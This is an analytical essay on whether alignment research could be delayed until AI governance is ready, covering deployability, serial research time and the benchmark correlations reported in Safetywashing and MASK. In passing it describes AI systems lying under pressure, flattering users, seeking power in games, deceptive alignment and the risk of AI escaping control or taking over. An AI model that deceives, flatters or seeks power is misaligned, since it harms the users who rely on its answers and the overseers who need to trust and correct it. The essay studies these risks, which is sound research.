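# Whether alignment research can be separated from capabilities research enough to be sequenced behind governance

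## What it would mean to hold alignment behind governance

Alignment research tries to make AI systems do what the people who build or use them intend. Most people who worry about powerful AI want more of this research, and soon. A smaller group of writers worries about what follows if it succeeds. AI that reliably carries out orders is easier to sell and easier to use in war, and institutions that could limit who gives the orders barely exist. One response is sequencing, which means deliberately letting the governance of controllable AI advance before alignment does.

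Suppose someone asks an AI assistant to clear the double bookings out of a calendar. Capability is what a system can do when it tries, as measured by tests of knowledge, reasoning and task completion. Here, that means whether the assistant can read the calendar, find the clashes and write to the people concerned. Alignment is getting the system to try to do what its developers or users intend. An assistant that deletes every appointment because an empty calendar has no clashes may be very capable, but it is trying to do the wrong thing. Deployability is how ready a system is for release and for people to rely on it, given its failures and the cost of guarding against them. If the assistant wrongly cancels one meeting in two hundred, a student may accept that, but a hospital will refuse the product or pay a clerk to check every change. Governance covers the laws, institutions and agreements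 that decide who may build and command powerful AI, and for what purposes. A small example would be a rule that employers may not use the assistant to look through their staff's medical appointments.

This is a narrow sense of alignment. *Misalignment or misuse?* (Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2025) defines the term in much the same way and separates it from the ethical question of whose goals an AI system ought to serve. *Alignment is not enough*, an essay on who should control advanced AI, calls the narrow notion "value-free" and contrasts it with strong alignment, in which AI serves the values humanity shares, or would share with better understanding. The case for sequencing concerns narrow alignment, which would be as useful to a dictator as to a hospital.

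### The argument step by step

AI developers have a commercial reason to work on alignment, because customers do not want unreliable AI. Governments and armies want it even less, since they cannot plan around a system that may ignore an instruction. In 2016 Microsoft released a chatbot called Tay on Twitter, where it quickly learned from users to post racial slurs and deny the Holocaust. In *Which Future?*, the physicist and writer Michael Nielsen (2026) treats Tay as an example of a company suffering commercially for skipping this kind of safety work, and thinks the failure helped push OpenAI and Anthropic to develop training methods that suppress such behaviour.

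The next step in the argument is that unreliability slows AI's use. In *Legible vs. Illegible AI Safety Problems*, Wei Dai (2025) distinguishes legible safety problems, which company leaders and policymakers can readily understand, from illegible ones, which are obscure to them. Leaders are unlikely to deploy a system while a legible problem is unsolved, so solving it removes an obstacle to deployment. Dai concludes that work on legible problems has low or even negative expected value, because it brings forward the deployment of artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that can do any intellectual work at least as well as people) and leaves less time to solve the illegible ones.

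Alignment therefore removes an obstacle, which is dangerous because of who might command the system afterwards. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung use *A* for the group of people whose goals a system is aligned to. Any member or faction of *A* can use the system for their own benefit, and the aims of everyone outside *A* have no influence on what it does. With most technologies, that would be ordinary unequal access. But Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung assume, as much of the field does, that AGI would be strong enough to dominate humanity, so a faction that controlled it could do the same.

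Whether the result is a race or a monopoly depends on how many such groups there are. *Alignment is not enough* imagines that a company, Onus, announces an aligned AGI tomorrow. Rivals may be only months behind, and each has a commercial reason to make its own model more capable than the alignment method is known to handle. A government may seize the system on grounds of national security. If neither happens, a handful of executives who answer to shareholders hold a power that no electorate gave them. A more legitimate body ought to take over, but states would need longer to negotiate one than Onus would have, so the planning has to come before the AGI. Together with the earlier steps, this seems to imply that every advance in alignment made before such a body exists brings the danger closer.

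Two of these steps are weaker than they look. Holding alignment back slows adoption only if buyers hold off on poorly aligned systems. A commenter on Dai's post doubted that they would, noting that the Pentagon announced a $200 million contract with xAI about a week after the "MechaHitler" episode involving xAI's chatbot Grok. One contract doesn't settle the matter, but the failure was public and easy to understand, and it did not deter one of the largest military buyers in the world. If that is typical, holding alignment back would slow adoption only a little and would leave worse systems in use in the meantime.

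Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung acknowledge that the step from alignment to concentrated power also has a gap. If *A* includes every being whose interests matter morally, nobody is left outside it, so alignment does not by definition lead to misuse. They also distinguish static alignment, where a system's goals match *A*'s current goals, from dynamic alignment, where they keep matching as *A* changes its mind. A long plan to seize power needs a system that keeps following its master through many changes of direction, so dynamic alignment is more useful to a would-be ruler. Their argument that alignment raises the risk of misuse ultimately depends on current practice, in which alignment techniques are general tools that anyone with enough access to a model can use to give it new goals.

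### Nielsen and the safety that markets supply

Nielsen (2025) had set out much of this a year earlier in *ASI existential risk*, the text of a talk dated 14 April 2025, to which he added a long postscript on 3 June. ASI stands for artificial superintelligence, AI that outperforms people at virtually any cognitive task.

Nielsen begins with a doomsday cultist who asks an ASI to design a virus that spreads like measles and kills like Ebola. An aligned system should refuse, but Nielsen thinks the refusal is fragile. He cites a group led by the biologist Kevin Esvelt, which needed only a few hundred dollars to retrain an openly available language model so that it gave far more help with pandemic agents. Armies and open-source developers will also draw the line between safe and dangerous knowledge in different places than a consumer company will. His argument rests on a more general claim that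 a deep understanding of nature serves good and bad ends alike. Quantum mechanics led to semiconductors and contributed to nuclear weapons, and it is hard to see how anyone could have had the semiconductors without the weapons.

Nielsen thinks the danger of ASI is the power it gives to whoever wields it, whether people or machines that have escaped their control. On this view, loss of control is one case of this danger. Even if every ASI obeyed its owner, owners would still be in conflict with one another, and each would have new means of destruction.

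Nielsen says so much safety effort goes into alignment because the market pays for it. *Which Future?* explains when this "market-supplied safety" works well. Airlines quickly and visibly lose passengers and money when aircraft crash, so they have a reason to prevent accidents, and deaths per passenger have fallen about fiftyfold in fifty years. Markets do badly when harm takes decades to appear, as with asbestos, or falls on third parties, as with air pollution. They are therefore good at preventing chatbots from insulting customers, but bad at preventing a dangerous discovery that becomes possible ten years later through another company's model. They undersupply what Nielsen calls external alignment, which means making the world outside the system safe. He compares this to fire safety, which societies improved by changing building materials and writing fire codes rather than by making matches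 safe. In the United States, spending on this had passed $300 billion a year by 2014.

Nielsen denies in the postscript that this is a case for leaving AI unaligned, though some of his first readers took it as one. He considers alignment a subsidiary goal and compares it to arm strength for an Olympic swimmer, which is probably necessary but harmful if the swimmer trains for nothing else. He goes further in a footnote, granting that safe ASI will need aligned ASI. When Steve Byrnes, an AI safety researcher and colleague, objected that alignment is the goal if a single ASI ends up in charge of everything, Nielsen replied that it remains a subsidiary one and that others will supply it anyway. His advice is about where one more person should put their effort, and he would direct that person to governance, a pause or slowdown, or new institutions.

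That falls well short of a plan to hold alignment back, and his economic argument suggests such a plan would be hard to carry out. If companies will pay for alignment whatever any one researcher decides, a researcher who abstains has little counterfactual effect, because others would do much of the same work. This reasoning is in tension with his harshest claim, that he believes many of the people doing alignment work at OpenAI and Anthropic have made human extinction or something similarly bad more likely. That claim is easier to defend about the field as a whole than about individual researchers. But anyone who wanted the whole field to wait would have to overcome the commercial demand that, on Nielsen's account, keeps it so well staffed.

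### Loyal machines and the old checks on rulers

Nielsen says little about how obedient AI would change politics inside a single state. A contributor to LessWrong, an internet forum that hosts much of the debate about AI risk, addresses this in an argument called the alignment trap. Rulers have always depended on unreliable people. Stalin could never be certain of his subordinates. The East German secret police relied on informants who made mistakes and sometimes changed sides, and Soviet planners could not process information fast enough to run an economy. Each weakness left some room for resistance. AI systems fully aligned with a ruler would remove that room, since they would be loyal, pass on information undistorted and not tire. More controllable AI is also more viable as a product, which attracts investment and makes the problem arrive sooner.

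The historical examples illustrate how disloyalty and muddle hampered dictators, but they don't show how much of the world's freedom depended on those weaknesses. Other forum members objected that nearly all of this applies equally to an AI system seeking power for itself, which would also coordinate perfectly with its copies and have no disloyal officials to fear. If the alternative to a human autocrat with obedient machines is rule by the machines, withholding alignment achieves nothing. One reply argued more narrowly that safety work could do harm if it helps people concentrate power more than it helps prevent an AI takeover, or if it reassures power-seekers who would otherwise have been afraid to build such systems. Research that demonstrates the dangers of AI does neither, and if anything makes power-seekers more afraid. A sensible form of sequencing would therefore distinguish between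 kinds of safety work.

### Two different orders

Sequencing is easy to confuse with the much more common proposal that safety should come before further capability. Alignment researchers usually took the second approach, which *What just happened?*, a 2026 post by a former OpenAI researcher, describes as "differentially advancing alignment over capabilities". This strategy, also called differential progress, means improving safety more than capability, compared with what would have happened anyway. Official bodies hold a milder version, that safety research should keep pace with capabilities. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) came out of a scientific meeting that Singapore organised in May 2026 to drive investment in safety research for that purpose. In a statement that AAP carried in *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and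 Emerging Risks* (2026), Yoshua Bengio, who chairs the report, called the gap between technological progress and effective safeguards a critical challenge.

The common view is that the world lacks alignment and capabilities should wait for it, whereas supporters of sequencing think the world lacks governance and alignment should wait for that. The two groups can therefore judge the same advance in opposite ways. If a new training method made existing models far more obedient but no more capable, supporters of the common view would welcome it without reservation. A supporter of sequencing would want to know who will command the models, and might prefer that the method had arrived ten years later.

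Both camps could support slowing AI as a whole, as several calls in 2026 proposed, because a general slowdown gives both alignment and governance more time. AI Impacts' *Let's think about slowing down AI* collects objections to a slowdown, including that safety work may be most useful when researchers do it just before they build a dangerous system. If early alignment work achieves little, postponing it until governance is in place would do little harm, but the work that matters would then fall into a short period at the end, when any delay in governance would be most dangerous.

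Few of the writers whose claims support sequencing recommend it. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung consider misaligned AGI a catastrophic risk in itself, and want both good governance and alignment methods that do not increase misuse. *Alignment is not enough* assumes that alignment is necessary and calls for more people to work on the question of control. Dai proposes making the obscure problems obvious to decision-makers, which he thinks is almost as good as solving them.

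Others are more hostile to safety work but don't propose delaying it until governance is in place. *AI Safety: A Climb to Armageddon?* sets out conditions under which safety efforts have negative expected utility: AI will inevitably fail, its failure does more harm the more powerful it has become, and safety measures let it grow more powerful first. Similarly, a climber who is certain to fall is better off without equipment that takes him higher. But if failure really is inevitable, agreeing on a treaty first would not help much either. *The case for stopping AI safety research*, a LessWrong post, makes the bluntest demand, but stopping research is different from delaying it until institutions are ready. The writer on the alignment trap comes nearest to the plan, suggesting that slowing AI may be wiser than safeguarding it and that researchers should consider keeping some safety work private,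 but readers still have to infer from the premises that governance should come before alignment.

Anyone who held alignment behind governance would have to choose between two versions of the policy, both of which let the rest of AI development continue. In the first, alignment research itself slows down while governments build institutions. A funder or regulator would then have to tell alignment research from capabilities research, and *What just happened?* argues that this distinction has lost most of its meaning. In the second, alignment researchers carry on, but somebody keeps their results out of products and armies until the institutions exist. A company or state would then have to leave a finished and profitable technique unused.

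## What kinds of separation the plan needs

Both versions of the policy require someone to separate alignment from the rest of AI development, but work can be separable in one sense and not in another. The capability test is whether a piece of alignment work makes systems able to do more. The deployability test is whether it makes them easier to release and rely on. A method might do this, and so turn a model into a product, without changing the model's abilities. The enforcement test is whether an outsider, such as a funder or regulator, can tell the work apart from other research and hold it back.

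The worry behind sequencing is mainly about deployability, but much of the writing on how to keep safety work separate is about capability.

### Capability and readiness for release

Hendrycks and Mazeika (2022), in *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research*, offer a practical way to check whether safety work also increases capability. They imagine a researcher trying to improve on model A's score on some measure of safety. Models B and C both score higher, but B has the same general abilities as A, while C has also become more capable across the board, a side effect they call a capabilities externality. They advise researchers to measure both the safety goal, such as how well a model detects unusual inputs, and some correlate of general ability, such as accuracy at recognising images. *Safetywashing* (2024) later examined how independent safety benchmarks are of capability.

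A researcher could pass this check and still change what a company does with its model. Suppose, for illustration, that a developer gains V if a released model works, loses L if it fails, and neither gains nor loses by withholding it. If the model fails with probability p, release has positive expected value when (1 − p)V is greater than pL, or equivalently when p is below V/(V + L). If V is 10 and L is 100, the threshold is 10/110, or about 9%. At p = 20%, the expected value of release is 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 100 = −12, so the developer withholds the model. If alignment researchers then cut p to 5% without changing the model's knowledge or skills, the expected value becomes 0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 100 = +4.5, and the developer releases it.

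In this example, alignment work changes the decision only when it lowers p below the threshold. Cutting p from 20% to 12% leaves the expected value at −3.2, so the developer still doesn't release the model. Cutting it from 5% to 1% makes the model safer, but the developer would have released it anyway. Greater capability can also raise the threshold. If a stronger model were worth 30 and L stayed at 100, the developer would accept any failure rate below 23%, and would release at 20% without any alignment work. Anyone who wanted to hold back only the alignment work that triggers a release would need to know V, L and p, which a developer has strong reasons to keep private.

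The developer's calculation also leaves out harm to outsiders. If a failure would do a further 100 in harm to them, the total expected value of release at p = 5% is 9.5 − 10 = −0.5. The alignment work has made release profitable for the developer but slightly harmful overall, whereas the worse-aligned model would have stayed in the laboratory and harmed nobody. Supporters of sequencing have this kind of case in mind.

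Competition weakens this effect. Kapelko (2026), in *A Pigouvian Matchmaker Mechanism for De-escalating the AGI Race*, uses a similar payoff, taken from an earlier model of the race by Tan. The first developer to release gets the larger share of the prize and pays the cost of development, and the other gets the smaller share. A misaligned system damages both equally, so the damage doesn't affect a developer's choice between going first and coming second. If the prize, damage and failure rate are still 10, 100 and 20%, the follower gets a fifth of the prize, and the leader pays 2 for development, then going first has an expected value of −15.6 and coming second −18.4. Both developers would be better off if neither released, but each would rather be first than second. Kapelko calls the range of prizes for which this happens the "Suicide Region". Inside it, a high failure rate no longer stops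 developers from releasing models, and holding alignment back leaves that rate at 20%.

Real release decisions involve more than a few payoffs, but researchers have noticed the same difference between making a model more capable and making it easier to deploy in their own work. *Representation Engineering* (2023), which presents ways to read and steer a model's internal activity, includes a questionnaire about the work's own risks. The researchers answered that their method nudges the behaviour of a fixed model and so does not broadly improve general capabilities. They also warned that it might make people less worried about deceptive alignment, where a model only appears to share its developers' aims, and that companies or countries might race harder as a result. *Capabilities ∩ alignment research*, a researcher's list of projects that serve both alignment and capabilities, tells capabilities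 researchers that one reason to take up alignment is that "it can enable the launch of products".

Hendrycks and Mazeika consider the objection that safety work will create a false impression of safety and lead developers to deploy sooner. In 2022 they thought it a bigger problem that many companies had no credible safety effort, though they said the field should guard against false impressions in the future. Their answer addresses false confidence, but not the case in the worked example, where the developer is right that the model has become safer and releases it for that reason.

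Over time, making a model more deployable can also lead to more capable models. *From AGI to ASI* (2026), a report on how AI might advance beyond human level, points out that developers cannot make good use of unsafe or uncontrollable systems for automated research, so alignment difficulties may slow capability progress. A company that trusts its model enough to let it work on the next one will probably get the next one sooner. Work that passes the capability test when it is released may therefore fail it a year later.

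### Which work depends on which

Some alignment is a by-product of capabilities work. Hendrycks and Mazeika note that pretraining, the long first phase in which a model learns from a large amount of data, makes models both more accurate and more robust. An AI agent with a better model of the world is less likely to cause unintended side effects, and one that plans further ahead may be more careful about irreversible steps. For example, a calendar assistant with a good model of office life will predict that nobody wants an empty calendar. To the extent that alignment comes about this way, it will appear in each stronger model even if every alignment team has closed. The only way to delay it is to delay capabilities, which is an ordinary slowdown rather than sequencing.

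Sequencing is easier if capabilities research depends on alignment research. Hendrycks and Mazeika argue that training a model on what users prefer tends to make it more capable, because users prefer smarter models. Work on truthfulness can have the same effect. It may improve a model's honesty, its calibration (how well its confidence matches its record) or its accuracy, and accuracy is a capability. A funder who holds such work back therefore slows capabilities too. This helps supporters of sequencing because it gives institutions more time, although people who want safety to come first regard the spillover as a defect in alignment research. A company would resist holding the work back more strongly, however, because it would be giving up ability as well as reliability.

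*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models both dedicated safety research and the safety knowledge that arises as a by-product of other work. The model follows competing laboratories from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Safety knowledge, S, grows each month at a rate proportional to ½ + ½√(s/s₀), where s is the share of computing power used for safety research and s₀ is its normal level of 5%. Even if s falls to zero, safety knowledge still grows at half its normal rate. The danger at any later moment is multiplied by e^(−S), so it shrinks as safety knowledge accumulates.

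Gan assumed that half rather than estimating it, but it allows a rough calculation of how much sequencing would increase the danger of misalignment and loss of control in this model. A year of learning at the normal rate multiplies all later danger by about 0.36. A year with no dedicated safety research multiplies it by about 0.60, which leaves the danger about two-thirds higher. The calculation leaves out the intended benefit of sequencing, which is less misuse of obedient systems in the meantime.

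Governance also reduces risk in the same model. In Gan's main scenario, the racing laboratories face a 75% chance of catastrophe. Requiring all of them to spend 25% of their computing power on safety lowers this to 53.6%, while a common rule on the pace of research lowers it to 4.1%. But the delay helps because safety knowledge builds up during the extra months. Each extra month also prolongs exposure to a risky system, and in a variant where all the danger comes from that exposure, slower development increases the risk. A government that held back alignment research while slowing the laboratories would lose part of the slowdown's benefit.

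### Serial time

Researchers whose work advances both capability and safety often defend it by its ratio of safety progress to capability progress. This defense appeals to differential progress, or differential technological development. Nielsen (2024), in *Notes on Differential Technological Development*, traces the latter term to a 2002 paper by the philosopher Nick Bostrom. Hendrycks and Mazeika accordingly recommend improving a "safety-capabilities ratio", though they would prefer safety research to avoid capability gains altogether.

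Nate Soares, who then ran the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that studies AI risk, argues in *A note about differential technological development* (2022) that a good ratio of alignment progress to capabilities progress may not be enough. He supposes that aligning an AGI takes 1,000 person-years of research. Of these, 900 can be split into five-year pieces and done in parallel, so 180 people could finish them in five years. The other 100 consist of four pieces that each take 25 years, however many people are available. If AGI is 26 years away, there is just enough time. But if some research completes all 900 parallel person-years and brings AGI two years closer, the project fails even though nine-tenths of the work is done, because the remaining pieces take 25 years and only 24 are left.

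Soares thinks that many people can share the work of studying how existing systems behave. Theory is more serial, because a field may have to build on slightly wrong concepts for years until a new generation finds better ones. He doubts that a large group could have produced general relativity quickly.

His figures are as much a problem for sequencing as for the people he was writing against, who advance capabilities and point to the alignment benefits. If AGI is 26 years away, the 25-year pieces of alignment research must start within a year. If all alignment research stopped for three years while governments built institutions and capability work continued, only 23 years would be left. The plan could then work only if the pause also delayed AGI by at least two years, which would require capability work to depend very heavily on alignment work. The five-year pieces could start as late as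 21 years from now, if enough people were ready to work on them then.

Someone who accepted these figures and still wanted governance first would hold back the behavioural work and let the theoretical work continue. That would suit the aims of sequencing quite well, since behavioural work is closer to products. Soares is more favourable to theory, including some that might advance capabilities, partly because he sees it as more serial and partly because he expects theorists to be more careful about what they publish.

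Soares invented all the durations in his model, and people who replied to his note mostly questioned whether real research works this way. One reader asked whether building AGI might also have serial parts. If so, an alignment researcher who helps only with the parallel part of capabilities work does not bring AGI any closer. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* describes a related possibility, that limits on parallel work could slow or prevent an explosion in technological growth from automated research. Soares's argument depends on the serial bottleneck being tighter for alignment than for capabilities, but his model contains no figures for capabilities.

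Another reader observed that his examples come from mathematics and theoretical science, which are unusually serial, whereas engineering can speed up a great deal in wartime. The reply was that alignment is not yet an engineering problem, since nobody knows even in principle what solving it would involve. A different objection is that, even so, researchers may not need a complete theory if they have a "craft" of alignment that is good enough for the next generation of systems, and can use those systems to improve the craft before the following generation. This would remove most of the need for 25-year pieces, but only if alignment stays ahead at each step, and a policy of holding alignment back would reduce that lead.

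Readers also raised a difficulty for both sides. Research that later proved to be the bottleneck had often looked easy to divide among researchers, so a funder who tried to protect serial work and postpone the rest would sometimes choose wrongly. One commenter wanted to quantify the effect on timelines, because almost any action affects when AGI arrives, and its other effects, such as changing the attitudes of the people building AGI, may often be larger.

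The craft reply has become stronger as AI systems have taken on more research. *Which questions can't we punt?*, a post from February 2026, argues that people should put off many questions about advanced AI, including much work on aligning superintelligence, until AI labour has multiplied the capacity for strategic research a hundredfold. Its guess is that this will take about five years, with a range of 18 months to 15 years. It makes an exception for some foundational questions that may need a lot of serial time. In *What Alignment Research Automation Should We Expect?*, Africa (2026) finds that the bottleneck is turning vague concerns into precise questions and judging which of them matter, and does not expect AI to take over that judgment within 18 months.

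Calendar time still matters even with AI labour. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) points out that if development goes twice as fast, researchers have half as long with each generation of AI before a stronger one replaces it. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) adds that safety research may be harder to accelerate than capabilities research because progress in safety is harder to measure. Soares's precise split between parallel and serial work is doubtful, but these are good reasons to think some alignment work cannot be left until the institutions are ready and then done quickly.

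Kapelko reaches a similar conclusion about ratios without assuming any serial pieces. The model has a fund that pays for alignment research, some of which leaks into capability. If ρ is the share that leaks, there is a critical value

ρ* = ταΓ / (ταΓ + κM).

τ is the time spent on safety research before release, α is how efficiently money turns into safety, Γ is how far the leading developer still is from the point of release, κ is how strongly leaked work speeds up the race, and M is the amount of safety learning still missing. If ταΓ equals κM, the critical value is one half. Below the critical value, a large enough fund can make systems safe before the leader releases, but above it no amount of money is enough. In a stricter version of the model, where safety accumulates gradually, any leakage makes a very large fund self-defeating. The critical value falls as release comes closer, so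 a ratio that was acceptable ten years before AGI may be too high two years before it.

### Telling the research apart

All of this assumes that someone can tell which research is alignment research. Richard Ngo, a researcher who has worked at DeepMind and OpenAI, thinks alignment and capability are primarily properties of AI systems, and that using the words to classify research by its effects causes confusion. Important findings tend to apply beyond the area they came from. Early physicists who studied the motions of the stars found laws that also govern objects on earth, and a real breakthrough in understanding neural networks would probably have many uses too. Researchers also disagree about which effects are good, because they disagree about how hard alignment is. Most machine-learning research improves performance on some narrow task, so it is neither alignment nor capabilities research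 in any sense that matters for AGI.

Ngo suggests sorting research by its approach instead. One dimension is whether it is concerned with how a system behaves on average or at its worst. The other is whether it tries to make something work, to study behaviour scientifically, or to understand the thinking that produces the behaviour. He offers these examples:

| | Average case | Pessimistic case | Worst case |
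|---|---|---|---|
| Engineering | Scaling (larger models and training runs) | RLHF | Robustness to attack |
| Science of behaviour | Science of training methods | Scalable oversight (helping people judge work they could not check alone) | AI control |
| Science of cognition | Concept-based interpretability | Mechanistic interpretability | Agent foundations (theory of goal-directed systems) |

Ngo calls work near the bottom right alignment research and work near the top left capabilities research, with a spectrum in between. This may help a researcher choose a project, but it would work badly for sequencing. RLHF, which helped turn language models into products, is right next to scaling. Agent foundations, the clearest case of alignment research on this scheme, is about as far from a product as anything in the field. A regulator who held back what Ngo calls alignment research would therefore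 stop theorists but not product teams.

Others would define alignment research by the researcher's goal, as whatever people do mainly to make AI aligned. Ngo objects that a team could then train a frontier model, say it wanted to study the model's alignment, and count as doing alignment research. The person who proposed this definition meant it as advice on what to work on, and said he was not thinking about which research to restrict. It would not work as a basis for restrictions, because a company can describe its goals however it likes.

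A more optimistic answer to doubts like Ngo's is that alignment does make AI more useful, but alignment research is only a very small part of capabilities research, even if that term covers anything that makes AI more desirable to a person or company. Faster chips, better programming tools and the transformer, the design behind today's language models, all count as capability and do nothing for alignment. The person who had raised the doubt replied that GPT-4 follows users' intentions better than GPT-3, mainly because of greater computing power, so perhaps chips do improve alignment. They do only if alignment includes succeeding at a task. If alignment concerns what a system is trying to do, a stronger model's better answers count only as greater capability.

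The small-subset answer suits people who want to delay capabilities research, since they can slow down chips without touching alignment. Sequencing instead requires stopping the small part, alignment research, while the rest continues. The same answer gives finding out what built-in drives would make an AI honest and kind as an example of alignment work that companies do not need. A competent system without those drives could be just as profitable for as long as its owners kept it under control. Companies would probably give up this work with little resistance. But because they do not need it, it does little to hasten release, so a supporter of sequencing would gain little by stopping it.

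Sorting papers by topic is feasible. *Whose Safety?* (Silva, 2026) used language models to classify 69,290 papers from ten conferences and found that the share about AI safety rose from 0.5% in 2020 to 6.4% in 2025. The researchers had to supply the definitions themselves, which they describe as their main design decision. They put work on interpreting highly capable systems under safety, but explanation methods for narrow or already deployed models under reliability. Each paper received only one label, based on its title and abstract, so the count cannot show how many safety papers also advanced capability.

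People can learn to agree on such labels too. For *Structuring the Space of Sociotechnical Alignment* (2026), three annotators judged whether papers were about alignment. Agreement between pairs of annotators ranged from 0.42 to 0.79 in the first round of 50 papers and from 0.66 to 0.96 in the second, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. But nobody had a reason to disguise these published papers, whereas a company that expected a regulator to stop its alignment research would soon start calling it product quality work.

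A regulator that tracked computing power instead could not tell the two kinds of research apart from that alone, because the same chips can do either. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026) quotes Anthropic's description of its computing power as "a single, fungible pool", which the company divides among research, model development, customers and internal use. An inspector who counted the chips would learn the company's total capacity but would have to rely on its records to find out how the chips had been used.

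Kapelko suggests that the alignment fund estimate how closely each project correlates with general capability and refuse to fund any above a ceiling. A regulator could use the same estimate to decide which projects to hold back. But it wouldn't measure deployability, and Kapelko concedes that for interpretability there is no agreed criterion even for the link to capability. Research on detecting jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to break its rules, may also help people write them.

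## How far safety scores and capability scores move together

Kapelko's ceiling on funding depends on measuring how closely a piece of safety work correlates with general capability, and benchmarks are the obvious way to measure this. A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks with a rule for scoring the results. Researchers have built dozens of them for honesty, fairness, resistance to misuse and other safety aims. If the models that do well on a safety benchmark are simply the ones that do well on everything, a company can train a larger model and advertise its higher safety score as safety research. *Safetywashing* is named after this practice.

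### From a table of scores to a correlation

The researchers made a table with a row for each model and a column for each of twelve capability benchmarks, on subjects such as school mathematics, medical exam questions and common sense. They rescaled every column to a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, so that a benchmark with widely spread scores would not count more than the others. They then used principal component analysis to find the weighted sum of the columns on which the models differ most, called the first principal component. If B is the rescaled table and v the list of weights, the models' capability scores are Bv. Among the chat models, which developers had trained further to follow instructions and hold conversations, Mixtral 8x22B scored highest, at 4.85, and the smallest Qwen model scored lowest, at −7.56.

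Scores on the twelve benchmarks were correlated closely enough for one number to capture most of the variation. The first component accounted for 78.3% of the variance among 27 base models, which had only been pretrained, and 70.8% among 26 chat models.

The study then reversed any safety score for which lower was better, and computed each safety score's Spearman rank correlation with the capability score. This measure uses only the order of the models. Suppose five models rank 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 on capability, from weakest to strongest, and 2, 1, 4, 3 and 5 on safety. Four models differ by one place between the two lists, so the squared differences add up to 4. For n models the correlation is 1 − 6 × (sum of squared differences) / (n(n² − 1)), which here is 1 − 24/120 = 0.8. The study would report this as 80%. Identical orders give 100% and exactly opposite orders give −100%.

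A rank correlation doesn't measure the size of a gain. In this example, safety scores of 20, 10, 40, 30 and 50 would give 80%, and so would 70.2, 70.1, 70.4, 70.3 and 70.5, although in the second case the strongest model is barely safer than the weakest. The researchers therefore also looked at slope, roughly how steeply safety rises with capability. *The Bitter Lesson for AI Safety Research* (adamk, Ren and colleagues, 2024) summarised the study on LessWrong, where a reader complained that the study's methods section never defined slope.

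The researchers compared their results with the correlations between pairs of capability benchmarks, which averaged 67.5% for chat models. MT-Bench, a conversation test that a language model grades, is above that average at 78.7%, and Chatbot Arena, where users vote between two anonymous models, is close to it at 62.1%. This comparison slightly overstates how much the two tests resemble capability benchmarks, because the safety figures are correlations with a combined capability score, which is less noisy than a single benchmark. The twelve capability benchmarks correlate with that combined score at 83% on average, partly because each is part of it. MT-Bench is slightly below that average, and Chatbot Arena is below all twelve except a set of competition mathematics problems.

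The study counts any correlation under 40% as low. If the 26 chat models were independent, chance alone would produce a correlation stronger than about 39%, positive or negative, one time in twenty. Eight of the models are different sizes of Qwen 1.5, so the real uncertainty is greater, and the smaller correlations are hard to distinguish from zero.

### Which safety aims track capability

About half of the safety benchmarks were closely correlated with capability. The figures below are for chat models, and a positive figure means that more capable models scored as safer.

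| Safety aim | Benchmark | What earns a high score | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overseeing work that people cannot easily check | QuALITY | Correct answers about long passages | 88.8% |
| Moral understanding | ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral judgments | 82.2% |
| Truthfulness | TruthfulQA, multiple choice | Rejecting common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| Satisfying users | MT-Bench | Good answers in conversation | 78.7% |
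| Fairness | Discrim-Eval | Treating groups alike in decisions such as loans | 33.2% |
| Calibration | RMS calibration error | Confidence that matches accuracy | 20.1% |
| Obeying rules under attack | RuLES Red Team | Keeping to set rules when a user tries to subvert them | 16.1% |
| Resisting misuse | Human-written jailbreaks | Refusing harmful requests in disguise | −31.4% |
| Avoiding power-seeking | MACHIAVELLI | Seeking less power in text adventure games | −46.1% |
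| Avoiding flattery | Sycophancy | Not repeating the user's preferred answer | −66.8% |
| Limiting weapons knowledge | WMDP, biosecurity | Failing questions on dangerous biology | −87.5% |

The high correlations mostly belong to tests in which a good score requires knowledge or skill. QuALITY is an ordinary reading test that oversight researchers borrowed. A model can pass ETHICS by recognising what most people think is wrong, even if it has no tendency to act accordingly. The tests of flattery and power-seeking better reflect alignment, in the sense of what a system is trying to do, and more capable models did worse on them. The researchers also suggest this distinction between knowledge and propensity, but warn against trusting it without measuring, because they found that plausible arguments about which benchmarks would track capability were often wrong.

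TruthfulQA's correlation with capability scores depends heavily on how answers are scored. When models wrote their own answers and a judge marked only whether these were true, the correlation fell from 81.2% to 32.8%. When the answers also had to be informative, it was 72.9%. A weak model can give a truthful reply such as "I have no comment" as well as a strong one can, but capability matters more when the answer also has to be useful.

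The figure for weapons knowledge is strongly negative almost by definition, since a model that knows more biology knows more dangerous biology. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) makes the same point with GPT-5, which testers may judge less safe than GPT-2 because, unlike GPT-2, it can help design weapons. The jailbreak result is more informative. Among base models, the correlation between capability and resistance to human-written jailbreaks was −79.2%. Base models have had no training in refusal, so the weaker ones probably resisted mainly because they could not write a competent harmful answer. The correlation was much weaker, at −31.4%, among chat models, which developers had trained to refuse to varying degrees.

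If these results hold, sequencing could delay only part of alignment work. Scores near the top of the table will rise with each larger model whether or not anyone works on them. The aims lower down need deliberate effort, which people could in principle postpone. But the researchers advise safety researchers to focus on the flaws that will remain as models grow, and to leave alone whatever scale will fix.

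### Newer models and newer tests

The 2024 study covered models that are now well behind the frontier, but later work has repeated parts of it with newer ones. Some of the same researchers also built a test that separates honesty from accuracy (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025, *The MASK Benchmark*). They first gave a model a task that rewards a false statement, such as drafting a press statement for someone with something to hide. They then asked it about the same fact several times without pressure to establish what it takes to be true, which they call its belief. A belief counts as inaccurate if it contradicts the facts, and a statement counts as a lie if it contradicts the model's belief. Across 27 models, the correlation with the computing power used in training was 87.3% for accuracy and −59.9% for honesty.

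Part of that fall may come from the scoring. A model that gives inconsistent answers counts as having no belief, so its answers can't be scored as lies, and small models are inconsistent more often. But leading models of the same period differed widely. Grok 2 lied in 63.0% of cases and Claude 3.7 Sonnet in 26.6%, which suggests developers' training choices matter a good deal.

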